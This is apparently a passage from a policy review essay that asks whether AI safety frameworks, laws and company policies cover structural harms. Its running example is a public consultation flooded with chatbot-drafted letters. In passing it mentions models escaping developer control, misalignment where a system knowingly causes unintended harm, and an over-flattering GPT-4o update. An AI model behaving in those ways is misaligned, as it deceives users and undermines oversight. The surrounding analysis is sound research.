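The usual list of harms (injury, environmental damage and property damage) is a bigger obstacle, because some societal harms are not on it. Suppose officials misread the public's views on a plan to shorten library opening hours. This damages only their understanding of the public. Nobody is injured, no ecosystem suffers, and the agency's property is intact because the comments are still on its computers.

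A conventional safety assessment can still include damage to an institution as a cause of some other harm. For example, if an air-quality regulator overlooks an engineer's warning in a crowded docket and approves a dangerous heater, people may die. Safety engineers already treat effects on the mind this way. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) explains that safety researchers study how a crowded cockpit display overloads a pilot mostly because an overloaded pilot may crash.

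This would bring some structural harms into AI safety without changing the list, but only those that someone can trace to injury, lost property or environmental damage. The misread library consultation would still be excluded unless safety engineers accepted damage to knowledge or institutions as a harm in its own right.

### Concept creep

Many people who write about AI safety have already widened the list. Fearnley and Habli describe this as concept creep, psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against less powerful children. The term later expanded to cover milder cases, such as unintentional or one-time acts (vertical creep), and new kinds of case, such as shunning, online abuse and adults' behavior at work (horizontal creep).

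Fearnley and Habli find both vertical and horizontal creep in AI. As an example of vertical creep, conventional safety assessments considered severe psychological injury, such as trauma, but AI safety researchers now also consider a chatbot's effects on mood and emotional wellbeing. Their two main examples of horizontal creep are existential risk and systemic injustice, in which they include both biased hiring tools and the erosion of democratic institutions.

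Fearnley and Habli count existential risk as a new kind of harm, even though human extinction would be the most severe possible damage to human health. Their reason is that writers on existential risk also worry about people losing their autonomy and their capacity to create value and meaning, which could happen without anyone dying. On this account, the catastrophic definition has moved away from the engineers' concept, so its supporters can't appeal to traditional engineering when they object that others have stretched the word "safety".

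Structural harm fits awkwardly into this scheme. Fearnley and Habli's example of eroded democracy is AI-generated fake news and propaganda, much of which is deliberate deception. "Systemic injustice" is also a poor name for a public consultation flooded with AI-generated submissions, because the flood could make officials worse at understanding everyone, rich or poor. The flooded consultation would still be a case of horizontal creep, because it involves a new kind of harm, regardless of severity.

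The evidence for creep compares quotations from governments, research institutes and academics with the definition used in safety science. It shows that many people now use "AI safety" more broadly than engineers use "safety". It doesn't show that any one group changed how it used the word, which would require a record of the same community's usage in different years. Fearnley and Habli partly concede this by saying that by creep they also mean the shift from safety in general to AI safety in particular. Some of what they call creep may be two fields using the same word differently.

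They nevertheless argue that there are reasons for the widening. Chatbots can hold personal conversations with millions of people, which earlier machines could not do, and the new dangers this creates need names. Another reason is concern for particular groups, because a conversation that most adults would shrug off may seriously harm a child or someone with depression.

Besides the pressure on developers to name the harms they mean, Fearnley and Habli see a benefit for risk assessment, because engineers who consider more kinds of harm better understand how risks combine and which trade-offs a system involves. In addition to the worries about overload and vagueness, they raise the concern that the field could become more divided. For example, many people connect work on existential risk with longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, and some researchers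 on safe and responsible AI don't want to be associated with that view.

Fearnley and Habli warn that the concept of safety becomes useless in practice if everything is a safety issue, but that a strictly traditional concept may miss serious effects of AI. They ask researchers and policymakers to state which concept they are using. They decline to call the broadening of the concept progress or regress, and they are right to do so, because we can't tell from a word's history whether its new meaning is a good one.

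### Adding psychological harm but not systemic harm

*Risk of What?*, an earlier paper that Fearnley and Habli drafted with eight others in January 2025, does take a side. It argues that safety should expand to include psychological harm but not systemic harm. It defines psychological harm broadly as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which includes passing frustration as well as serious illness, and cites the regulation of social media as a precedent. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological".

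Fearnley and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out systemic harm. The first is that including it would overload safety engineering, a worry they share with Tasioulas and Albergotti. The second is that assessing it poses "intractable" challenges for current methods. Safety engineers identify a risk, analyze its likelihood and severity, and decide whether it is acceptable, but systemic harms develop slowly and indirectly, and politics, culture and the economy influence them. Fearnley and colleagues also cite other researchers who argue that nobody can identify such risks directly by testing a model's outputs.

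The resulting boundary is strange because it places a chatbot that briefly annoys its user within the scope of safety but excludes one that helps make public consultations useless. Fearnley and colleagues can answer that a system can cause a harm that is in scope and still be safe, since annoyance will usually be an acceptable risk. They assign systemic harms to "ethical AI", a wider category that contains safe AI and also covers social, political and economic harms, and they don't claim that systemic harms are unimportant.

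Safety engineers have extended their list of harms before, which weakens Fearnley and colleagues' argument about method. The paper itself describes how environmental damage became part of safety assessments with help from outside specialists. Like systemic harm, pollution is slow, indirect and dependent on what many people do. An engineer can measure the concentration of a pollutant in a river, but there is no comparable unit for how well an agency understands the public. The case against including systemic harm therefore rests on a lack of measures, which researchers might be able to remedy.

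*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety less restrictively, as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The phrase "use of AI" directs attention to the whole setting, including the people who rely on a model and the pressures on them, such as staff shortages. Habli also interprets causation broadly enough to include social influences, so a harm that arises from thousands of ordinary uses can meet the causal part of the definition.

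Habli takes no firm position on which kinds of harm AI safety covers. He says that threats to democratic institutions, misinformation and discrimination matter whether they belong to AI safety or to responsible AI, and that engineers should take them into account where they are causally relevant. For example, a safety measure should not unjustly restrict people's freedom. Engineers would therefore have to consider institutions when designing a safeguard, but Habli doesn't say whether a system that damages only an institution is unsafe.

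### Where the system ends

Even with a longer list of harms, engineers would have to decide what they are assessing. Dobbe was responding to the first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published a week earlier. Its glossary defined a system as one or more AI models combined with components such as a user interface or a content filter, and safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that these definitions leave out the users and the organization around them. The definitions direct attention to better models and filters and away from other remedies, such as staff training, new procedures or a ban on some uses.

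This criticism applies to the flooded agency. An inspector who looked only for harmful outputs would miss the problem, because the thousands of letters are polite and accurate. The problem is visible only if the system under study includes the agency's procedure for reading them. In Dobbe's view, engineers should first set safety goals for the whole system and then work out what each part must do.

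Dobbe goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron", because nobody can establish that a model is safe without knowing what people will use it for. For many safety-critical settings, Dobbe recommends a simpler system built for the task. That might work for a hospital choosing software, but it wouldn't help an agency that receives letters people wrote with a chatbot, because the agency didn't choose the chatbot.

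Dobbe's paper is a policy brief and doesn't analyse any AI system in detail. Its claim that system safety can also serve values such as fairness, privacy and justice is plausible, but its examples come mainly from aviation, roads and medical devices, where the central harm is physical. Widening the system boundary reveals more causes but doesn't determine which effects count as harms.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had already proposed a way to study a larger system. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divided evaluation into three layers:

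| Layer | What researchers examine | Example for misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and its technical parts | How often the model states something false |
| Human interaction | People using the model | Whether users believe the false statement |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the natural environment | Whether people lose trust in shared sources of information |

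The third layer matters most for structural harm. Weidinger and colleagues gave the example of knowledge production and creative work becoming more uniform as many people use the same systems. A test of one answer can't detect this, because each answer may be good and the loss appears only when someone compares many people's work. Weidinger and colleagues also noted that an effect too small to find in one user can be substantial across a society.

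They then collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 10, 2023. Most of these evaluations tested capabilities, and evaluations of systemic impact were rare. The count probably missed some relevant work, since it included only evaluations that researchers had applied to a generative AI system, and a sociologist studying newspapers or courts might not have described their work that way. It is still good evidence that few of the people evaluating models in 2023 were studying systemic impact, where a structural harm would appear.

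### The ability to notice and correct errors

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue most directly for treating damage to institutions as a safety failure. They suggest that the most consequential failure may be the gradual loss of the means by which people and organizations detect, dispute and correct errors. Hospitals and airlines often make mistakes, but they stay safe partly because someone reports the mistake and has the authority to stop what is happening, and because the organization learns from it. A technology that weakens these arrangements can make a small error rate dangerous without increasing it.

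They group the risks into five layers, according to what a deployed system needs to preserve:

- Epistemic integrity means that users can see how strong the evidence for an answer is.
- Control integrity means that the system follows only legitimate instructions and stays within its permissions.
- Temporal integrity means that it remains safe over long conversations, stored memories and updates.
- Organizational integrity means that an institution can still audit the system, overrule it and say who is responsible.
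- Ecosystem integrity means that the wider supply of information stays varied and open to checking.

Control integrity mostly concerns malfunctions and attacks, while structural harm belongs mainly under the last two. One example is "fictional human oversight", in which an organization requires an employee to approve every AI recommendation but gives the employee too little time, evidence or authority to reject one. Each case is still recorded as reviewed by a person. This can happen even when the model performs as well as its developer promised.

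Safety engineering can cover institutions without counting damage to them as a harm in itself. A broken fire alarm hasn't hurt anyone, but a safety inspector would still want it repaired. If peer review, audits and public consultations protect people from bad medicines and bad rules, then weakening them is like disabling an alarm, so the damage matters even before anyone can identify a victim.

The analogy doesn't cover everything that institutions do. People value courts and consultations partly because they give everyone a hearing, which isn't a way of preventing accidents. The flooded agency also differs from Kasneci and Kasneci's main cases, in which an organization adopts AI and then stops checking it. The agency may use no AI at all, and the individual letters may contain no errors, but the agency becomes less able to find errors in its own proposal.

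Kasneci and Kasneci describe their paper as a perspective and do not estimate how common these failures are. Some of the studies they cite took place in laboratories or simulations. Their claim that AI is eroding society's capacity to correct itself is therefore a hypothesis, though it is more testable than most because they suggest an indicator for each problem. For example, to test whether human oversight is real, an organization could plant known errors in the material and count how many reviewers catch. They warn that nobody has validated these indicators across different settings.

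### A hazard analysis of a public consultation

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the usual procedure: engineers define the system and its setting, identify the hazards, assess and reduce the risks, and record why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They keep doing this for as long as the system is in use. Habli thinks this analysis is feasible for AI with a specific purpose but much harder for general-purpose models, because their developers often avoid specifying a purpose and the organizations that deploy them can't inspect them closely.

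An analyst can avoid part of this difficulty by starting with the institution. Unlike a chatbot, a public consultation has a single purpose. One constraint, analogous to the reactor's, might be that officials must find every significant objection before they write the final rule. The analyst can then ask what might violate that constraint without knowing which model each commenter used.

Fearnley and colleagues use a bow-tie diagram to illustrate how to assess psychological harm. The diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In their example, the event is a chatbot producing toxic content. They place preventive measures, such as more adversarial testing, between the causes and the event, and measures that limit the damage between the event and its consequences.

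The same diagram works for the flooded agency. The unwanted event is that officials overlook a significant objection. One cause is that thousands of letters make the same point in different words, and asking commenters to submit new evidence separately would be a preventive measure. One consequence is a final rule with a serious defect, and a review after the first year would limit the damage. The example suggests that identifying the hazards is the easier part, at least for a single institution. It doesn't refute the charge that systemic harms are intractable, since the diagram contains no probabilities.

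To estimate the likelihood, the agency could adapt Kasneci and Kasneci's idea of planting errors. It could hide 20 comments containing important facts in a mock docket and ask staff to find them. One group would search among letters that people wrote unaided, and another among the same number of letters drafted with chatbots. If the first group found 18 and the second found 11, the agency would have evidence that AI drafting makes objections harder to find. Another test with more letters would show how much volume adds to the problem. Neither test would show whether officials can still judge how strongly people feel, because a mock docket has no correct answer to that question. To test that, the agency would need to compare officials' impressions with another source, such as a survey of the people affected.

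Severity is harder to estimate. An overlooked objection might concern anything from a misplaced comma to a poisonous chemical, so the agency would have to judge each rule separately. Harm to the institution itself, such as a loss of public trust, has no agreed scale. Safety engineers face a related problem with the largest harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that if a system has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of that harm seems infinite, and multiplying it by likelihood no longer helps anyone decide.

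British regulation requires risk in such cases to be "as low as reasonably practicable". An organization must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. An agency could follow this rule without putting a price on public understanding. A separate box for new evidence costs little, so the agency should probably add one. Interviewing all 40,000 commenters would be expensive, and a ban on AI drafting would be hard to enforce and would exclude people who struggle to write. The principle helps the agency compare safeguards, but someone still has to judge what is disproportionate.

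In safety engineering, a risk owner, also called a duty holder, decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. When AI-generated submissions flood a public consultation, the most plausible risk owner is the agency, because it controls the procedure, even though it didn't create the problem. The operator of a chemical plant likewise has to prepare for storms that it didn't cause.

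However, an agency might accept the risk too readily because the public suffers most of the harm from a bad rule. Habli argues that the people affected, or representatives they trust, should take part in deciding what is acceptable. The agency couldn't rely on written comments alone, because their value as evidence is in doubt, but it could hold hearings or convene a panel of residents.

Some shared goods have no plausible owner. A journal's editor can test whether reviewers still catch planted errors and hire more reviewers if they don't, but nobody has the same authority over the whole scientific literature. If every journal protects itself by rejecting doubtful papers more quickly, authors can send those papers elsewhere. Each editor could complete a sound hazard analysis while the checking falls to the journals least able to do it.

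## What official reports, laws and company policies cover

A company that sells an advanced AI model in Europe must follow the definition of risk in the EU's AI Act, even if philosophers or safety engineers disagree with it. Government reports and company policies have less force than law, but they influence which harms officials study and which tests engineers run.

Each of these documents covers only harms that meet some condition. The harm may have to reach a certain severity, such as a minimum number of deaths, or involve a wrongdoer, a malfunction, or a capability that only the best models have. A public consultation full of honest, accurate letters that people drafted with chatbots meets none of these conditions. Several documents do mention harm to democracy or public knowledge, so officials or companies often recognize this kind of harm but make nobody responsible for preventing it.

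### Two international reports

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Governments set up this series of reports after the 2023 summit in Britain to give policymakers a shared account of the evidence. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, worked on the second edition, which makes no policy recommendations.

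The flooded agency is a systemic risk under this scheme, which defines systemic risks as those that come from "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI". The agency's case involves no malicious user or malfunctioning model. But the edition has only two chapters on systemic risks, one about jobs and one about human autonomy, and neither is about public institutions.

Bengio and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean a person's capacity to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. Most of the chapter concerns individuals, such as people who accept a system's suggestions because checking takes effort, or who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. In a short passage closer to the comment case, they warn that the growing use of AI to generate information at scale may degrade both the information people receive and the information others have about them. An agency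 that can't interpret its comments has worse information about the public. But their examples are factual errors and models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and neither explains what the agency has lost if every letter is accurate and sincere.

The same chapter raises the possibility that small losses of autonomy could build up across economic and political systems until they cross some threshold. Bengio and colleagues consider this highly speculative and say researchers lack methods for detecting it.

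Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that consumer complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints people wrote themselves. The estimate appears in their chapter on influence and manipulation, which they classify under malicious use, but it fits the comment case better because a customer with a genuine grievance has no malicious purpose. If the estimate is right, some institutions respond to the quality of the writing as well as the merits of the complaint, so ordinary drafting help can mislead them.

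The first edition, from January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the second edition drops. It also had a section on the manipulation of public opinion. The second edition keeps the topic of manipulation, and its chapter also discusses unintended effects, such as psychological dependence on products that developers have optimized for engagement. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because scientific understanding is most limited there. They also wanted to complement other assessments, including one by a new United Nations panel.

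This is a sensible way to divide up the work, but it makes the report a poor guide to what AI safety includes. Chatbots could already draft a convincing letter to an agency in 2023, so the flood of such letters doesn't arise at the frontier. It meets the report's definition of a systemic risk but falls outside its focus. Dobbe's complaint that the first edition left out users and organizations was about a different restriction.

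The UN panel took on the broader assessment. Its 40 members serve independently of governments and companies, according to the United Nations (2026) announcement of the panel's first findings. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and they plan a comprehensive report for 2027.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has a section on how AI can erode "the shared reality". It describes three consequences for public institutions:

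- Epistemic erosion is the gradual weakening of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood.
- The liar's dividend is the advantage a wrongdoer gains because deepfakes exist, which makes real evidence easier to deny.
- Synthetic consensus is AI-generated content that simulates broad public agreement where none exists.

The term "synthetic consensus" doesn't fit the comment case, where the agreement is real because every sender holds the view in the letter. Officials there can't tell how much the senders know or how strongly they feel. A real docket might contain both this problem and faked agreement, as the one in Los Angeles may have. "Epistemic erosion" comes closer, although the letters may contain no falsehoods, and officials instead lose a way to judge effort and expertise.

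The United Nations panel also argues that governance should focus less on individual outputs and more on the systems behind them, because decisions about design and deployment are the main causes of harm. This approach would help with a chatbot that a company has tuned to be persuasive, but it would help the agency less, because no single company's design decision causes the flood. The report also warns that the concentration of AI development in a few hands could make knowledge and culture more uniform, which is more clearly a structural harm.

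The panel says that science poorly understands how individual conversations with AI lead to outcomes such as epistemic erosion and changes in civic participation. It adds that existing studies capture snapshots and miss how events build up over time. The panel's mandate is to inform governments without prescribing policy, so naming these harms creates no duties.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

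The AI Act creates duties, but it uses "systemic risk" more narrowly than Bengio and colleagues do, as they point out. The general definition of risk in the European Commission's *Article 3* matches the one used in safety engineering. Article 3(65), as the EU adopted it in 2024, limits systemic risk to a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that use the models.

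The Act's recitals describe risks more broadly. A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and can help courts interpret it, but it doesn't create duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists examples of systemic risk that include "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes", along with major accidents and the spread of false content. Misleading the officials who run a consultation is plausibly a negative effect on a democratic process.

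The obstacle is the word "specific", because the risk from these letters is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. If the most advanced models all disappeared tomorrow, people would draft their letters with older or cheaper models, and the agency would receive about as many. Finding unknown flaws in banking software is different, because if only three models can do it, removing them would remove most of the danger.

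The definition is also relative, because the "most advanced" models change every year. A model might be among the best in the world when it is released. Three years later, dozens of models could surpass it, but it could be so cheap that every word processor includes it and people use it to write a hundred times as many letters. Its effect on public consultations would have grown, even though its capabilities would no longer count as high-impact. The test suits dangers that depend on what a model can do, but works badly for harms that depend on how many people use it.

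The Act does take a model's reach into account, but its systemic-risk duties cover only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Help with drafting a letter is not specific to those capabilities, even when a company has a hundred million users. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, a model can also count as presenting systemic risk if its reach gives it a significant impact on the EU market. The most popular chatbots also tend to come from companies that build advanced models, so the duties will apply to many of the firms whose products people use to write letters.

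The EU has since changed parts of the Act. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces provisions from a consolidated text of July 27, 2026. They let the Commission specify limits on some requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, such as screening job applicants. A general chatbot that a resident uses to write a letter has no such purpose, so the rules for high-risk systems would not have helped the agency even before these changes.

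### How the EU's list of risks shrank

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they meet their obligations. Independent experts wrote it in several rounds, with comments from companies and civil society. Their first version included risks to knowledge, but the last version mostly left them out.

The chairs of the working groups presented the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in November 2024. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the draft lists six types of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale discrimination, and persuasion and manipulation. The examples of persuasion and manipulation are election interference, loss of trust in the media, and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge".

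Homogenization was an odd example of manipulation, because millions of people can receive similar answers without anyone manipulating them. Still, it was the closest the Code came to covering a structural harm to knowledge. Its inclusion also suggests that the drafters didn't at first think the Act excluded such harms.

In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that they were refining their approach to proportionality. They described their work on the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mainly as streamlining and clarification, but it also moved risks to fundamental rights from the core list to a second category of risks that companies had to address only if they found them in their own models. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters reasoned that general-purpose models have many uses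 that the developer doesn't directly know about, so the businesses that build products on the models should be responsible for those uses.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group with an office in Brussels, argues in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters read the Act too narrowly by treating a risk as systemic only if high-impact capabilities cause it. The group points out that Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and harm to privacy, which the third draft made optional to consider.

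The drafters have the better argument about the wording of Article 3(65), since a risk can hardly be specific to certain capabilities if those capabilities do nothing to cause it. But CDT's argument better fits what worried the legislators, because Recital 110 treats systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and a flood of letters grows mainly with reach.

The drafters' point about responsibility is also weaker for chatbots than for other products. If a bank builds a loan-screening tool on another company's model, the bank knows far more about its customers than the model's developer does. When a resident drafts a letter in a developer's own chatbot, there is no business in between to which the developer could pass the responsibility, though the developer still couldn't stop the flood of letters alone.

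The final version, from July 2025, appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It has four specified risks, which every company that signs the Code must assess:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation means the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" that targets large populations or important decision-makers. Officials who write regulations might count as important decision-makers. A resident who asks a chatbot to improve a letter isn't strategically distorting anyone's beliefs. An advocacy firm that generated thousands of letters for people who had never heard of the issue would come much closer to meeting the definition. The definition doesn't mention homogenization or trust in the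 media.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to democratic processes and to freedom of expression and information. Companies have to consider the number of users as a possible source of risk, and the Code recommends gathering evidence through interviews with ordinary people and community consultations. It also invokes the precautionary principle and asks companies to take current adoption rates into account. A company could find support in these provisions for studying its effect on public consultations. But it would have to treat that effect as a systemic risk only if the effect met the essential requirements that the Code takes from Article 3(65), starting with the link to high-impact capabilities.

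The chairs who led the drafting defend this focus by citing the Act, which at its core defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. They wrote the chapter assuming that the obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations (floating-point operations). The chairs warn that hundreds of models may pass this threshold within a few years. They ask the Commission to update it and to state clearly that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Companies would then know whether the rules covered them, and a small AI Office could concentrate on a few of them. However, the rules would exclude harms from ordinary models even more firmly.

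Another reason for the focus is that some other risks are hard to measure. The Code asks companies to set measurable tiers of risk, which they must define in terms of model capabilities, and to decide in advance what they will do when a model reaches each tier. This approach works for testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack, but not for a flooded docket. A test in which staff search for planted comments measures the agency rather than the model, and the result would depend on the agency's procedures and the number of letters. The Future of Life Institute text, however, allows companies to use other criteria for risks outside the four specified ones. The difficulty of measuring such a risk therefore explains why it isn't on the mandatory list, but doesn't justify refusing to consider it.

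### The United States and Britain

American federal guidance treats safety as one of several characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as fairness and transparency. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, follows an international standard in defining a safe system as one that does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A system that misreads a consultation about library hours endangers none of these, but the framework's examples of harm also include harm to democratic participation. A system can therefore be safe in NIST's sense and still cause harm that the framework asks organizations to manage.

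NIST's July 2024 profile for generative AI comes closer to covering the evidence about knowledge and institutions. Its 12 risks include "information integrity", which concerns how easily people can now produce and spread content that doesn't distinguish fact from opinion or fiction. Another risk combines harmful bias with homogenization. The profile fits the comment case only loosely, since the letters are honest, and organizations don't have to follow it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework. Voluntary guidance can recognize a wide range of harms because it places little burden on anyone, but a new government can easily remove them from the guidance.

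State laws on advanced models have more force and a much narrower scope. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

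The words "single incident" would exclude the flooded agency even if the damage were enormous, because the threshold treats a large harm that accumulates slowly the same as a small one. If agencies across California misread their consultations for ten years and adopted rules that caused hundreds of deaths, no single incident would have killed more than 50 people, and no model would have built a weapon or escaped. Legislators had a practical reason for this wording, since a prosecutor can investigate an explosion much more easily than a decade of slightly worse regulations.

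New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model that acts with little human involvement and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Neither the bill as passed nor the amended version would cover the comment case.

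When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it focused the institute on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime. The institute also studies loss of control, so a harm can fall within its remit without a human wrongdoer, but a flood of sincere letters poses no obvious threat to security. The institute still supports work on wider questions by providing the secretariat for the international report by Bengio and colleagues, which has a chapter on human autonomy, but that role doesn't oblige it to investigate those questions itself.

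### What AI companies include

Google DeepMind's researchers have given an unusually clear account of why a company might leave structural harm out. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas of risk according to what drives them:

- In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm.
- In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
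- In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, where changing one person's behavior or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

The flooded agency is a good example of a structural risk in this sense. Shah and colleagues' account resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 essay because Allan Dafoe is an author of both. But Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment. They leave out structural risks because each often needs its own solution, and because these risks are much harder for developers to address, since they often call for new norms or institutions. They also cover only risks severe enough to significantly harm humanity, because people can't wait to observe harm on that scale before deciding how to prevent it. The flooded agency would therefore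 fall outside the paper's scope even if the paper included structural risks.

Their argument about control is largely correct for public comments, since no single developer could stop the flood of them. But a developer could help by publishing an estimate of how many letters to public agencies its users draft each month, which no agency can find out for itself. Bengio and colleagues report that limited access to data on real conversations hinders research on human autonomy, and it is a problem here too.

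Shah and colleagues acknowledge that risks outside their scope are important, and they expect some of their technical work to help with structural risks. For example, if developers learn to train models to follow almost any specification, regulators could require behavior that is hard to define precisely. Google DeepMind researchers had proposed studying systemic impact in 2023, so the company was aware of the problem when it wrote a safety strategy that set it aside.

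Most leading developers also have a frontier safety framework, a policy that describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks cover different risks, and one of the clearest differences is whether they include persuasion.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, but dropped it in the April 2025 version. Under the newer version, the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including by limiting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying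 and by investigating misuse. The limit on lobbying might affect an advocacy firm that mass-produces letters, but would hardly affect a resident who writes one.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but wrote that it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, as a capability that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale.

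These differences matter for political deepfakes and deceptive chatbots, but not much for the agency flooded with letters. All three companies focus on how strongly a model can influence people. The letter writers use a model to express views they already hold, and the officials who read the letters may not change their minds, but they learn less from each letter than they used to. Even if a company adopted the strictest possible limit on persuasion, its users could still flood the agency.

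### The comment case in each document

In the table, "named without duties" means a document names the comment case, or a closely related harm, without requiring anyone to act on it.

| Document | Date | What triggers coverage | Comment case |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) | February 2026 | Capability: risks at the frontier, whether from malicious use, malfunction or wide deployment | Named without duties, as degraded information |
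| UN panel's preliminary report (United Nations) | July 2026 | No fixed threshold | Named without duties, as epistemic erosion |
| EU AI Act, Recital 110 (European Commission) | 2024 | Capability and reach | Named without duties, as an effect on democratic processes |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(65) | 2024 | Capability, plus a significant impact on the EU market | Left out |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (Future of Life Institute) | July 2025 | Capability; intent for harmful manipulation | Left out, though companies may study it |
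| NIST framework and generative AI profile | 2023 and 2024 | Any harm to people, organizations or the environment | Named without duties, but not as a matter of safety |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Severity in a single incident of a listed kind | Left out |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | June 2025 | Severity, plus a weapon or crime-like conduct by a model | Left out |
| UK AI Security Institute's remit | February 2025 | Severity, plus security implications | Left out |
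| Google DeepMind's safety approach (Shah and colleagues) | 2025 | Severity, plus misuse or misalignment | Named without duties, as a structural risk |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Severity and measurable capability | Left out |
| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy | October 2024 | Severity and capability | Left out |
| Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework | September 2025 | Severity and capability; intent for manipulation | Left out |

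## Theories of how acceptable AI outputs can damage institutions and knowledge

These documents contain little about how a chatbot that works well could damage institutions or public knowledge, but researchers have proposed several mechanisms. Some are based only on arithmetic about how much officials can read, while others come from economic models in which people stop learning because they get good advice. Each depends on assumptions that may hold in some institutions but not others.

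### Seven mechanisms and their relation to alignment

Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe seven ways in which AI could weaken the loop of input, processing and feedback between a government and its public, and they ask how much improving alignment would help with each.

| Mechanism | How it works | What better alignment could do |
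|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people rely on a few similar models, so public debate uses fewer ways of framing a problem | Help in part, because current alignment methods cause it |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that please their users harden the views those users already hold | Help in part, for the same reason |
| Congested bureaucracy | People send more than officials can read | Almost nothing |
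| Epistemic flood | Plausible content costs less to make than to check | Prevent blatant fakes, but not the flood |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an AI system reached a decision | Make explanations more reliable, but not reduce the number of decisions or the legal secrecy |
| Normative centralization | A government that buys a model also takes on its developer's values | Little, because the model is behaving as its developer intended |
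| Power concentration | Governments and companies depend less on citizens' work and cooperation | Almost nothing |

An earlier draft of the paper, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, February 2026), made the simpler claim that such risks persist even if researchers solve the alignment problem. The March version limits that claim to congestion, floods and the concentration of power. This is an improvement, because developers can reduce some of the other risks. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after finding that it had made the model too flattering. But developers could not make a similar change that would return the time needed to write a letter to an agency to an hour.

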